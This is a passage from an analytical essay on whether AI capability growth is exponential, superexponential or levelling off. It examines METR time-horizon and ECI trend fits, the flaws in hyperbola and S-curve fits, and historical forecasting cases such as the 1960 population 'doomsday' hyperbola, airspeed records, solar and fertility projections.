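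The doubling time gets shorter as the starting date moves later, so the horizon has grown faster than a single exponential. One speed-up in 2024 would produce this pattern, because the periods overlap and the longer ones average slow early growth with fast recent growth. METR's estimates therefore don't show that growth sped up three separate times.

The estimated average doubling time since 2023 barely changed, from 131 days in January to 129 days later, so later estimates of about four months don't necessarily show a slowdown from 89 days. If the horizon had kept doubling every 89 days or faster, the average should have fallen further, although METR's correction in March lowered recent horizons and may hide some of that fall.

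One later model gives a rough test of the three January doubling times. In METR's January table, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes. Reaching 16 hours takes about 1.6 more doublings, which would happen by October 2026 if each took 196 days, by June at 131 days, and by April at 89 days. According to Globaia, an AI information site, the longest horizon had reached roughly 17 hours by April, just beyond METR's reliable range. The 89-day doubling time fits best, but this is weak evidence because METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.5 alone ran from 170 to 729 minutes.

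The slow trend had already misled forecasters. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR employee, notes that the 2019–2025 trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours at the end of 2026. The author made forecasts in January 2026 and found them much too conservative a month later.

There is less evidence of continuing acceleration in the ECI. It has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, which is what we would expect if progress had sped up only once.

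METR's finding that Anthropic has been progressing about twice as fast since October 2025 may be evidence of a speed-up. The estimate was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR attributes most of this to AI doing research work. A company that is catching up can speed up while the best score across all companies rises steadily. On Epoch AI's own index, Anthropic's best model was about 3 points behind the leader in early October 2025, and Claude Fable 5 took the lead the following June. Closing that gap accounts for about a fifth of Anthropic's gain in that period.

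It's also unclear whether Anthropic's change is another step. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone support a valid case for a jump at Claude Mythos with no other change in pace, but he argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. Including them raises the estimated speed-up from 1.7 to 1.9 times. Another analysis, *Over eight months of progress in two*, suggests that Anthropic may have trained Mythos with more computing power than expected from the company's own trend. In that case, later models could return to a slower pace.

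One of METR's caveats, as reported in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), is that progress may have been unusually slow in the baseline period, which would exaggerate the speed-up. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't repeat the test. The estimate is still stronger evidence of recent acceleration than anything in the public scores.

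### What can make a steady trend look bent

Over short periods, the measured rate of progress depends heavily on the start date. From GPT-5 Pro in October 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the best ECI score rose at 18 points a year. From GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026 to mid-August, it rose at only 2.5 points a year, because no model after Fable 5 had set a record by then. Someone could use the first period to claim acceleration and the second to claim a plateau, though both come from a series that Epoch AI fits with one straight line.

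Release timing causes similar problems. If a company finishes a model and holds it back for three months, public progress looks flat and then jumps. A busier release schedule can also look like faster progress. To guard against this, Epoch AI repeated its April study with daily values, drawing straight lines between successive records. It also tried using only the main numbered releases from three large developers, and its broad conclusions didn't change.

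Changing the tasks used to test AI can change the measured trend even when AI itself hasn't changed. When METR replaced its old set of tasks in January 2026, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Comparing a growth rate from the old set with one from the new set would therefore show a speed-up that comes partly from the change in tasks.

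Developers can also train for the kinds of tasks that benchmarks measure. Scores then rise faster than general ability, and the trend bends upward when that training starts. WeirdML's steady trend fits this explanation, though one benchmark is weak evidence. Anthropic may also tune its models more to its internal tests than to outside ones, which would inflate its index.

The growth rate of a total can rise even when each of its parts grows at a steady rate. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives the combined revenue growth of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, as 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold, so Anthropic's share of the total was rising. If 90% of initial revenue grows at a steady 3.5-fold a year and the other 10% at a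 steady 10-fold, the total grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third.

### The dispute over a hyperbola

In August 2025, a post on an online forum fitted a hyperbola to METR's time horizons and predicted a singularity within months. The formula was

H = C/(t_s − t)^q

where H is the horizon, t_s is the date at which it becomes infinite, C is a scale factor, and q controls the shape. With q at 1, the singularity came out in November 2025. With q at 2 it moved to May 2026, and with q at 3 to November 2026. The hyperbolas had much smaller errors than an exponential, which seemed to show that the horizon was heading for infinity.

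The comparison was seriously flawed because the post fitted the hyperbolas to the horizons in minutes but the exponential to their logarithms. It then compared the errors in minutes. A fit in minutes gives the most weight to the longest horizons. Missing a 4-minute horizon by half is an error of 2 minutes, while missing GPT-5's 137 minutes by 10% is an error of about 14, which counts nearly 50 times as much once squared. A fit to logarithms depends on percentage errors, so it gives the first miss far more weight than the second. The exponential was therefore bound to look bad on the largest values.

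Another forum user refitted the exponential in the original units, which reduced its total error from 1.29 to 0.107. The hyperbola with q = 2 had an error of 0.141 in the user's first calculation and 0.209 in a fuller one. On a log scale, the hyperbola fit much worse than the exponential. The original author accepted the correction and added it to the post.

The correction removed the evidence for a hyperbola, but it didn't show that growth would stay exponential. A double exponential fitted about equally well and predicted much faster growth. An S-curve that predicted much slower growth also fitted well. All of these comparisons tested the curves on the same data used to fit them. Later data counted against the two earliest predicted singularities, in November 2025 and May 2026, because METR's time horizons were still finite after both dates.

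A later argument for a hyperbola used the human-relative horizon, the measure that gave Opus 4.5 a horizon of more than 800,000 years. It is the task length at which a model's success rate falls to that of METR's human testers. If the success rate on a task of length d is σ(α + β log₂ d), the model and the humans are equally reliable at

H = 2^((α_h − α)/(β − β_h))

where α and β describe the model, and α_h and β_h the humans. The slope β is negative, because success falls as tasks get longer. It was −0.39 for the humans, −0.58 for GPT-5 and −0.40 for Opus 4.5. As the model's slope approaches the human one, the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and the horizon shoots up. Up to late 2025, this horizon had doubled every 1.9 months. A test using AIC favoured a hyperbola for it, but an exponential for METR's ordinary 50% horizon.

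The infinity comes from how this measure is defined (a coordinate singularity). Even if models' slopes improved by the same amount every year, the horizon would become infinite when the slope matched the human one. The fitted slopes are also very noisy. When METR tested several ways of predicting results on unseen tasks, giving every model the same slope worked best. With a common slope, the denominator would stay constant, and there would be no reason to expect a hyperbola. The AIC result also left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, and its author warned that it depended heavily on which models were included.

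Another argument for superexponential growth in horizons is that the planning and error-correction skills needed for tasks of several weeks should also work for tasks of several months. A reader commenting on Todd's blog objects that people don't develop this way, since a junior software developer may handle projects of a few weeks well and still be unable to lead a large project for years. The same reader adds that even if horizons must eventually become infinite, this doesn't tell us when.

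### Testing for a plateau

In late 2024, after press reports that larger models were improving less than their developers had hoped, some commentators claimed that scaling had hit a wall. A flat trend is the easiest forecast to test, because any new record counts against it. At the start of November 2024, the highest ECI score was 137, set by o1-mini. By the end of that year o1 had reached 143, and in June 2026 Claude Fable 5 scored 162. On METR's older set of tasks, the horizon rose from 22 minutes for o1-preview in September 2024 to 289 minutes for Opus 4.5 in November 2025, a 13-fold increase.

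A narrower version of the claim, that making models larger without training them to reason was giving smaller gains, held up better. Non-reasoning models continued to improve, but at only about 6 ECI points a year, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 5 points below o1 despite coming out two months later. Epoch AI's line for non-reasoning models still didn't flatten. It ends with GPT-4.5 in February 2025 because Epoch AI counts every later model as a reasoning model.

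A period of little progress is also weak evidence of a ceiling. After GPT-4 came out in March 2023, the best ECI score rose by only 0.3 points in nearly a year, from 126.2 to 126.5. The fastest progress in the series came soon afterwards.

Records of real work also count against a plateau in 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, which is higher than the March rate on the shorter tasks. Naam points out that the task length at which OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted. That is a good reason to doubt the fastest forecasts, but the task length was still growing.

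The ECI line predicts a score of about 170 for a model that sets a record on 31 December 2026, with a 90% prediction interval of 166 to 176. A score below 166 would suggest that progress has slowed, and a score above 176 would suggest a second acceleration.

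## Fitting an S-curve and judging its ceiling

Fitting a logistic curve means estimating its initial growth rate, its ceiling and the date of its inflection point. Early data are usually enough to estimate the growth rate well, but they contain very little information about the ceiling or the inflection date. A curve can therefore fit every early data point closely and still have a ceiling that is wrong by a factor of a thousand.

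### Two ceilings with the same beginning

Two logistic curves start at 1 and at first double every period, but one has a ceiling of 1,000 and the other 1,000,000.

| Periods | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 1,000,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.9 | 8.0 | 1.01 |
| 6 | 60 | 64 | 1.06 |
| 8 | 204 | 256 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 506 | 1,023 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 999 | 512,000 | 512 |

After six periods the curves differ by 6%, far less than METR's error bars of roughly a factor of two each way. They don't differ by a factor of two until period 10, when the lower curve has just passed its inflection point. With many models, an analyst can average out some of the noise, but not an error that affects all of them, such as a wrong estimate of how long the tasks take people.

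The analyst doesn't know the growth rate either, which makes the problem worse. If the higher curve doubles every 1.015 periods instead of every period, the two curves stay within about 3% of each other for the first six periods. A small error in the growth rate can therefore hide a thousandfold difference in the ceiling.

Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain why this happens with a more general equation:

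dx/dt = k · H(x) · x

H is the damping, which starts at 1 and falls to 0 at the ceiling, K. For a logistic curve, H is 1 − x/K. Early data can be used to estimate H only at low values of x, but the ceiling depends on H at high values. Suppose H is the smaller of 1 and 2 − 2x/K. Growth is then exactly exponential until x reaches half the ceiling, so even infinitely many perfect measurements of x below 500 couldn't distinguish a ceiling of 1,000 from one of 1,000,000.

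An analyst who assumes a logistic curve will still get a definite estimate of the ceiling, but it comes mostly from the assumption. For example, if the first buyers of a new product behave very differently from everyone else, their purchases contain no information about how many people will eventually buy it.

A falling relative growth rate doesn't even establish that there is a ceiling. *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models* (2026), a study of epidemic models, includes the equation dx/dt = rx^p. When p is below 1, the relative growth rate falls as x rises, but x never stops growing. With p at 0.9, each doubling of x cuts that rate by about 7%. For a while, the curve looks much like the early part of an S-curve.

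### Fitted ceilings are usually too low

When the data contain so little information about the ceiling, estimates of it are mostly too low. Sandberg and colleagues simulated a disease outbreak and refitted a logistic curve as new cases came in. Until the real inflection point, the fits kept placing it close to the date of the latest data. A logistic curve's inflection point is at half its ceiling, so these fits put the ceiling at about twice the current level. They recommend treating a ceiling fitted before the inflection point as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think damping is strong from early on.

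Marketing researchers noticed the same problem in the 1990s. They often forecast sales with the Bass model, an S-curve in which some people buy a product independently and others copy earlier buyers. *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* (Van den Bulte and Lilien, 1997) fitted the model to twelve innovations and found that when the observed number of buyers rose by 10%, the estimated ceiling, meaning the size of the whole market, rose by about 5%. The true ceiling may sometimes have moved too, for example because the population grew, but the same drift appeared in simulations with a fixed ceiling and data that followed the Bass model.

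Under realistic conditions, the method could underestimate the size of the market by 20%. The bias depended on the noise, the number of data points and how far the latest point was from the true ceiling. Adding parameters to make the model more realistic made the estimates drift more.

*Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field's methods, warns that fitting programs flatten an S-curve as early and as low as their constraints allow, and that noisier data make this worse. It recommends choosing the fit with the highest ceiling, which usually means giving more weight to recent data.

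Researchers have also tried to work out how much data is enough. In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007), Modis estimated that he had fitted at least 15,000 S-curves to historical data over 22 years. He and Alain Debecker also fitted about 35,000 to simulated data, and *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* tabulates the uncertainties. Their rule of thumb applies to data that cover at least half of the S-curve, with an error below 10% on each point. METR's errors are much larger, and people disagree about whether AI has covered half of its curve. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) found an extremely wide range of possible ceilings using simulated data from only the early and middle parts of a logistic curve.

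### A bend without a ceiling

Even a real slowdown may not lead to a plateau. In *Predictability*, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) modelled the first wave of COVID-19 in Spain, allowing for people entering and leaving confinement. They fitted the model to daily active cases up to 29 March 2020, about two weeks after the lockdown began. By then the curve was clearly bending.

The model fitted the past data well but didn't settle whether the epidemic would peak. The lockdown brought it to a peak in 26% of the fitted scenarios, while in the rest cases kept growing exponentially at a slower rate. The peak came around 18 April, after Spain had tightened the lockdown on 30 March, so 26% wasn't necessarily a bad estimate at the time.

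Castro and colleagues repeated the exercise with error-free simulated data from the growing phase of an epidemic. Even then, the range of possible futures was very wide, and adding more data points didn't always narrow it.

AI capability could also shift from one exponential to a slower one, although it doesn't spread like a virus. If developers can no longer give reinforcement learning a larger share of their computing power, progress could slow but continue as total computing power grows. An analyst who fitted a logistic curve during the slowdown would infer a ceiling that doesn't exist.

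### The S-curve fitted to METR's data

In their February 2026 preprint, Ge and colleagues fit the simpler S-curve to 15 models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve has its inflection point in June 2025, and its mean squared error is 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

This comparison, which appears to favor the S-curve decisively, has the same flaw as the first comparison of hyperbolas with an exponential. The error is in squared minutes, so the few models with the longest horizons dominate it, whereas METR fits the logarithms of the horizons. With 15 models, a mean squared error of 340 means a total of about 5,100, which a single miss of about 71 minutes would produce.

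For example, a logistic curve with the same inflection date, drawn through METR's values for o1-preview (22 minutes) and GPT-5 (137 minutes), levels off at about 3 hours 40 minutes. It gives GPT-4 a horizon of 16 seconds, while METR measured 5.4 minutes on the same tasks. That error is a factor of 20, but it would add less than 2 to the mean squared error. An S-curve can therefore do very well on mean squared error while fitting most of the early history badly.

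Ge and colleagues report that METR also considered a logistic curve and found an inflection point far in the future. Two groups thus fitted the same kind of curve to METR's horizons, but one put the inflection point in the past and the other far ahead. Differences in how they counted errors could explain much of this gap. The data contain so little information about the ceiling that technical choices like these can determine the result.

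Nguyen and Fithian's re-estimate of how hard METR's tasks are for AI also gives reason to doubt that progress slowed in 2025. They found that difficulty hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models' horizons were in the lower of these ranges for most of 2023 and 2024. Measured by difficulty, progress in those years was probably slower than the horizons suggest, which makes later progress look faster by comparison.

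Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few models to hold any back for testing, so they judged every curve on the data they had fitted it to. They also call their comparison of errors unfair, because they fitted the curves by minimising different quantities.

A later version, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, has the firmer title *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Its abstract repeats the claim that the inflection point has already passed, and also calls for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

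### Base ability and reasoning

The second model in the preprint has a better rationale. It treats a model's horizon as the result of two technologies:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base ability is what a model can do without training to reason, and reasoning ability is what that training adds. Each follows its own logistic curve. γ₁ and γ₂ are constants, and the reasoning term is zero for models that don't reason. In the fit, base ability reached its inflection point on 21 November 2024, soon after the first reasoning models came out, and reasoning ability was projected to reach its inflection point on 6 June 2026.

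On this view, the METR trend looks exponential because reasoning began improving quickly just as base ability was levelling off. Without another breakthrough of the same size, progress would soon flatten.

This model has a mean squared error of 204. Replacing both logistic curves with exponentials raises the error to 2,875, which Ge and colleagues take as a sign that S-shaped growth is more plausible. But they fitted these versions to the successes and failures on individual tasks, not to the horizons used to calculate the error. Only the simple S-curve was fitted directly to those horizons, which gave it an advantage on this measure.

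They also prove a theorem about several technologies whose effects multiply, each following a logistic curve with a later inflection point than the one before. Their combined growth is exponential at first, then slows as one technology after another levels off, and finally stops.

A product of logistic curves alone can never have shortening doubling times. When quantities multiply, their proportional growth rates add. Each logistic curve's rate, k(1 − x/K), falls from the start, so the sum of those rates also falls.

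METR's doubling time has shortened at least once, which is a problem for the pure product as a model of AI. The pure product also implies that reasoning training was already multiplying capability in 2019, years before anyone used it in these models.

When logistic curves add instead, the total's doubling time can shorten, for the same reason that the combined revenue of AI companies grew faster as the faster-growing company gained share. Suppose an old technology has levelled off at 100. A new one starts at 1, doubles every year at first, and has a ceiling of 10,000.

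| Year | Old technology | New technology | Total | Growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 101 | 1% |
| 3 | 100 | 8 | 108 | 7% |
| 6 | 100 | 64 | 164 | 38% |
| 9 | 100 | 487 | 587 | 75% |
| 12 | 100 | 2,906 | 3,006 | 53% |
| 15 | 100 | 7,662 | 7,762 | 13% |

For about nine years the total grows superexponentially, even though neither technology ever does. Someone looking only at the total could easily, and wrongly, conclude in year 0 that progress had stopped or in year 9 that an explosion was starting.

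The formula that Ge and colleagues fitted counts as a sum because of the "1 +". Multiplied out, it is γ₁ × base plus γ₁γ₂ × base × reasoning. The second term can start small and grow quickly, so growth in the horizon can accelerate when reasoning starts improving quickly. Their theorem covers only the pure product, so it doesn't rule this out. With either a sum or a pure product, progress stops once every component has levelled off.

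So the forecast of a plateau depends on the list of components. Ge and colleagues accept this, and say that curve fitting can't determine whether another breakthrough like reasoning is coming. They say that is a question for people who know the field.

### How the forecasts turned out

METR's later measurements provide a test of the logistic curve drawn above. The table compares that curve with two exponentials that start from GPT-5 in August 2025, one with METR's original doubling time and one with its January 2026 estimate for models since 2023. The logistic curve's values are 55% higher in the table than in the drawing, to match GPT-5's horizon on METR's newer tasks.

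| | February 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S-curve | 5 hours | 5 hours |
| Doubling every seven months | 6 hours | 8 hours |
| Doubling every 131 days | 9 hours | 13 hours |
| METR's measurement | 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) | At least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview) |

All three forecasts were too low, and the S-curve was the furthest off. Measurement error is unlikely to explain this. Even the largest corrections only lower Opus 4.6's horizon to about seven hours, above the S-curve's adjusted ceiling of 5 hours 40 minutes.

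There was evidence against the fitted ceiling before the preprint came out. Claude Opus 4.5, released in the same month as the last model in the fit, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's older tasks, above the unadjusted ceiling of 3 hours 40 minutes. The error bars were too wide for that one measurement to be conclusive, but the next two record horizons were also evidence against the ceiling.

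Scott Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, gives the fit first place in his "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame". This is a bit harsh, since Ge and colleagues said they weren't making a rigorous forecast. But although their simple S-curve had less than a tenth of the exponential's error on past data, it predicted the next two records less accurately than the exponential did.

The two-part model is harder to judge because its forecast doesn't diverge from METR's exponential trend, which doubles every seven months, until July 2026. We therefore can't use the results from February and April to choose between them. Both forecasts were too low for those months. By July, METR's tasks were too easy to measure the best models.

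METR's extended task set gives some evidence about the months since. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially in November 2026 on tasks with automatically checkable answers. GPT-6 Astra's success on tasks that take people about a week is also evidence against a mid-year plateau. This evidence is imperfect because METR changed the tasks, and Kinniment and colleagues say capabilities are getting harder to measure.

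We can't yet fit a curve to AI progress on work that depends on judgement. For example, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing new AI evaluations, while models a year earlier were clearly below it. These ratings rank the models but don't measure how much they improved, so an S-curve for this kind of work could have almost any ceiling.

### When the data can't determine the ceiling

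One response is to fall back on a very general guess. Alexander suggests Lindy's law for anyone who treats AI progress as a black box: expect a trend to continue for about as long as it has lasted so far. In its simplest form, the chance that a trend that has lasted T years will last at least another t years is

T/(T + t)

If the current trend began in 2019, it has lasted about seven years. The chance that it ends within another two years is then 1 − 7/9, or 22%, and the chance that it lasts at least seven more years is 50%.

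The answer depends heavily on the starting date. If the relevant trend began with reasoning models in 2024, T is about two years and the chance that the trend ends within another two years is 50%. Alexander admits that the choice of 2019 is somewhat arbitrary, and he isn't sure what the underlying probability distribution would mean for AI. The rule is still a useful check on anyone who expects a trend to bend immediately without giving a reason.

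The same kind of guess works for the height of the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues note that if we know only the current level, a natural best guess is twice that level. Under the simplest version of this assumption, the chance that the ceiling is at least m times the current level is 1/m, which gives a 10% chance of at least another tenfold rise and a 0.1% chance of a thousandfold one. But they have regularly seen ceilings far above twice the current level, so twice is probably too low even as a rough guess.

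Guessing that the ceiling is twice the current level also makes no sense on the ECI, which isn't a ratio scale. On METR's time horizon, that ceiling would leave very little room for an intelligence explosion, so we would be answering the most important question with a guess based on almost no information.

Knowing something about what drives the curve helps in estimating its ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues tested this by generating five noisy points before the inflection point of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, and repeating the experiment 500 times. Their estimates of the ceiling averaged 0.88 when they also had to estimate the growth rate from the points, and 1.04 when they already knew it. Individual estimates varied much more than these averages. The method also assumed that the ceiling was between 0 and 2, and nobody has bounds that tight for AI.

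## Checking the forecast against past technologies

An analyst who can't find a ceiling in the data can check how forecasts turned out for a group of similar past trends, called a reference class. For each trend, the analyst notes whether the forecast was for continued acceleration, levelling off or no change, then compares it with what happened. It's best to express the error as a ratio, so that errors in forecasts of aircraft speeds and birth rates can be compared.

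The result of this check depends on which past cases AI progress is compared with. AI progress could belong with technologies such as aircraft, or with self-reinforcing processes such as the growth of the human population. People also remember the forecasts that failed badly, so famous cases are better evidence of how forecasts go wrong than of how often they do.

### The population singularity

The best-known forecast of runaway growth appeared in *Science* in 1960, under the title "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, had collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They fitted a hyperbola to them:

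N = K/(t₀ − t)^k

N is the population, t is the year, and t₀ is the date when the formula gives an infinite population. The best fit had K = 179 billion, k = 0.99 and t₀ = 2026.87 (13 November 2026), with a margin of five and a half years either way on t₀. Its typical error on the past data was about 7%. Because k is almost 1, the population on this curve doubles whenever the time left until t₀ halves.

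In the usual models of animal populations, crowding lowers the growth rate, which produces a logistic curve. The three researchers argued that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might cope better with nature and grow faster. They therefore let the growth rate rise with population, as a₀N^(1/k), where a₀ is a constant. With k close to 1, this makes dN/dt roughly proportional to N², the standard equation for a hyperbola. In *1960*, Alexander (2019) describes this feedback as technological, with a growing population driving technical progress that in turn supports more people.

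They also calculated how well earlier rulers could have predicted the date from the evidence of their own time. Charlemagne would have come within 300 years of it, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. By 1960, they wrote, the error was down to about ten years. According to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* (1960), von Foerster didn't believe that the population would become infinite, and used the equation to draw attention to his point.

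The table compares the curve with the dates at which the world population passed each billion.

| Year | Actual population | Population on the hyperbola |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 3 billion | 2.8 billion |
| 1974 | 4 billion | 3.6 billion |
| 1987 | 5 billion | 4.7 billion |
| 1999 | 6 billion | 6.8 billion |
| 2011 | 7 billion | 12 billion |
| 2022 | 8 billion | 45 billion |

The forecast did very well for about three decades. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports that it was closer to the actual population than many demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s. Umpleby's website lists a 1987 follow-up in *Science* called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The actual population fell below the curve in about 1993, and by late 2022 the curve was more than five times the actual figure.

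The growth rate had begun to fall much earlier. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen dates its peak to the early 1960s, according to UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026). Another estimate puts the peak at 2.1% a year in 1968. On the hyperbola, the growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left until the predicted date, which was only 1.7% in 1968 and didn't pass 2.1% until about 1980. The real population had been growing faster than the curve, so it stayed ahead for some 25 years after its growth rate began to fall. Someone who checked only the level in 1987 would have thought that the acceleration was continuing, when the growth rate would have shown that it had stopped.

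The hyperbola implied that the population would be growing by about 25% a year by November 2022, which would require roughly one baby a year from every woman of childbearing age. A forecaster in 1960 could have used this biological limit to work out that the formula would fail before its final date, but not that it would fail within a few years.

The feedback broke because people had fewer children as they became richer, so better technology no longer led to faster population growth. Alexander suggests that AI could restart the loop by turning money into researchers. If it does, judging by the population record, hyperbolic growth could last a very long time while every part of the loop works, but could end within a decade if one part stops.

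### Airspeed

Airspeed is the clearest case of a long rise followed by no change. A propeller plane, the Messerschmitt Me 209, set a record of 755 km/h in 1939. Jets passed it within a few years, and in July 1976 a Lockheed SR-71, whose turbojets worked partly like ramjets at high speed, reached about 3,530 km/h.

Between those two records, speed doubled about every 17 years. At that pace, the record would have reached about 28,000 km/h by 2026, roughly the speed of a satellite in low orbit. The SR-71's record still stands, so an exponential forecast made in 1976 would now be too high by a factor of eight.

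A forecast in 1976 of no further change would have been exactly right for half a century, but few people looking at the data then had grounds to make it. Earlier engines had also approached their limits, and each time a better one had replaced them. Astral Codex Ten argues that forecasting the stop would have taken both an engineer who knew the engines' limits and an economist who could see that no country had enough reason to pay for the next kind.

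The limit wasn't purely physical, since the X-15, a rocket plane launched from a bomber, had already flown at more than 7,200 km/h in 1967. It doesn't count towards the record for jet aircraft that take off under their own power. The ceiling on this chart therefore depends on both what the record-keepers count and what people will pay for.

### Solar power

Forecasters have also made the opposite mistake of expecting a trend to level off too early. A chart by A. E. Hoekstra, which Astral Codex Ten reproduces, compares solar installations with the forecasts in successive editions of the *World Energy Outlook*, the International Energy Agency's annual report. The editions repeatedly forecast that yearly installations would level off or even dip, but installations kept rising.

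If the number of installations stays the same each year, total capacity rises in a straight line rather than staying flat. The mistake was to project that straight line when total capacity was curving upward, as it would if, for example, yearly installations grew by 25% a year.

| After | Yearly installations compared with the forecast | Total added since the forecast, compared with the forecast |
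|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.25 times | 1.25 times |
| 5 years | 3.1 times | 2.1 times |
| 10 years | 9.3 times | 4.2 times |

After one year, the forecast is only slightly too low, so the forecaster can blame the error on an unusually good year. If they then start again from the new, higher level and make the same assumption, the next forecast will also be too low. Ten forecasts made this way can each be slightly too low after one year and far too low later.

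The Agency presents its main scenarios as the results of particular government policies, not as predictions. Since policies change, this is a fair defence of any one scenario, but a weaker one of a long run of misses in the same direction, which readers could have corrected for.

### Fertility

The United Nations' projections of the fertility rate, the average number of children per woman, are a better test because the UN publishes the numbers country by country. Astral Codex Ten accuses the UN of repeatedly expecting falling rates to flatten out just after each new projection.

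The table below tests this for five countries. The projections come from the United Nations' *World Population Prospects*, the 2015 edition for Colombia and Iran and the 2017 edition for the others. The straight line extends each country's average fall between 1990–95 and 2010–15 for another 15 years.

| Country | 1990–95 | 2010–15 | UN projection for 2025–30 | Straight line for 2025–30 | Recent rate |
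|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia | 2.84 | 1.93 | 1.69 | 1.25 | 1.01 |
| Thailand | 1.99 | 1.53 | 1.43 | 1.19 | 0.87 |
| Tunisia | 2.98 | 2.25 | 2.00 | 1.70 | 1.45 |
| Turkey | 2.90 | 2.12 | 1.88 | 1.54 | 1.48 |
| Iran | 3.95 | 1.75 | 1.49 | 0.10 | 1.35 |

The recent rates are for 2024 or 2025. Turkey's rate comes from Pielke's *The Global Fertility Crisis is Worse than You Think*, and the rest come from Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*.

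The UN's projections were too high in all five countries. For Colombia and Thailand, they were more than 60% above the recent fertility rate. The UN also expected Thailand's rate to recover to 1.59 by mid-century. The straight-line projection was closer in four of the five countries, but it was still too high in those four because fertility fell faster than before.

In Iran, however, the straight line gives an absurd 0.1 children per woman. Most of Iran's fall had happened by 2005–10, when the rate was 1.79, and the UN was right that the fall had slowed. This failure almost cancels the line's advantage elsewhere, leaving its average miss across the five countries at 0.42 children per woman, compared with 0.47 for the UN. A method can be right more often and still do little better on average, so a reference class should record the size of the misses as well as their number.

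These countries aren't a random sample. The recent rates for four of them come from a paper by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who argue that the UN's projections have been too high. The miss was much smaller for the whole world. In 2015 the UN projected a rate of 2.38 for 2025–30, and in 2024 it put the 2026 rate at 2.23. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick estimate at most 2.19. Qazinform reports that the UN has also cut its projected population for 2100 by about 9%, from 11.2 billion to 10.2 billion.

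A wrong starting point can cause part of an error like this. The UN Population Fund's 2022 report put South Korea's fertility rate at 1.1, according to The Asia Business Daily's *South Korea's Total Fertility Rate 1.1... 'World's Lowest' for 3 Consecutive Years* (2022), but South Korea's statistics office had recorded 0.81 for 2021. A projection that starts a third too high will be wrong even if it predicts the shape of the curve correctly.

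In 2021, South Korea's official forecasters expected the fertility rate to reach a low of 0.70 in 2024 and then rise. Two years later, they expected it to keep falling, to 0.65 in 2025 (The Japan Times, 2023). The actual rate was about 0.72 in 2023 and 0.75 in 2024 (IntelliNews, *South Korea's population could shrink by 85% within century, new study warns*). The 2021 forecast of a turning point was nearly right, but the forecasters abandoned it just before the rate rose.

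### Successive S-curves

Airspeed rose for decades because new engines kept replacing old ones. Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, described this pattern in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), though his main subject was the growth of science itself. Science had grown roughly exponentially for about three centuries, and he pointed out that the exponential growth had to end, because otherwise there would eventually be more scientists than people.

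Price also noticed that a curve that levels off can start rising again. One of his examples was the energy of particle accelerators. Each design followed something like an S-curve, improving quickly and then slowing as it approached its limits. New designs replaced old ones, and the record energy across all of them rose roughly exponentially. Price sketched some of his S-curves over the data by hand, so his charts are better as illustrations than as statistical evidence.

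Computing hardware has a longer run of replacements. Calculating machines used electromechanical relays, then vacuum tubes, then individual transistors, and then chips that combined many transistors. In the mid-2000s the clock speed of ordinary processors stalled at a few billion steps per second. Manufacturers turned to chips that do many calculations at once, and total computing power kept rising. Someone who predicted in 2005 that computing power would level off along with clock speeds would have been wrong.

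The overall trend keeps going because new methods keep raising the ceiling. If each new method raises it by a factor of m, and one arrives every D years, the record grows over the long run by a factor of m^(1/D) a year. With m at 10 and D at 10 years, the record doubles about every three years.

| Time between new methods | Doubling time of the record |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.5 years |
| 10 years | 3 years |
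| 20 years | 6 years |
| No further method | No further doublings |

If the gaps between methods keep shrinking, or each method brings a bigger gain than the last, the record grows superexponentially. A slowdown in one technique is weak evidence that the whole field is slowing, since another technique could follow.

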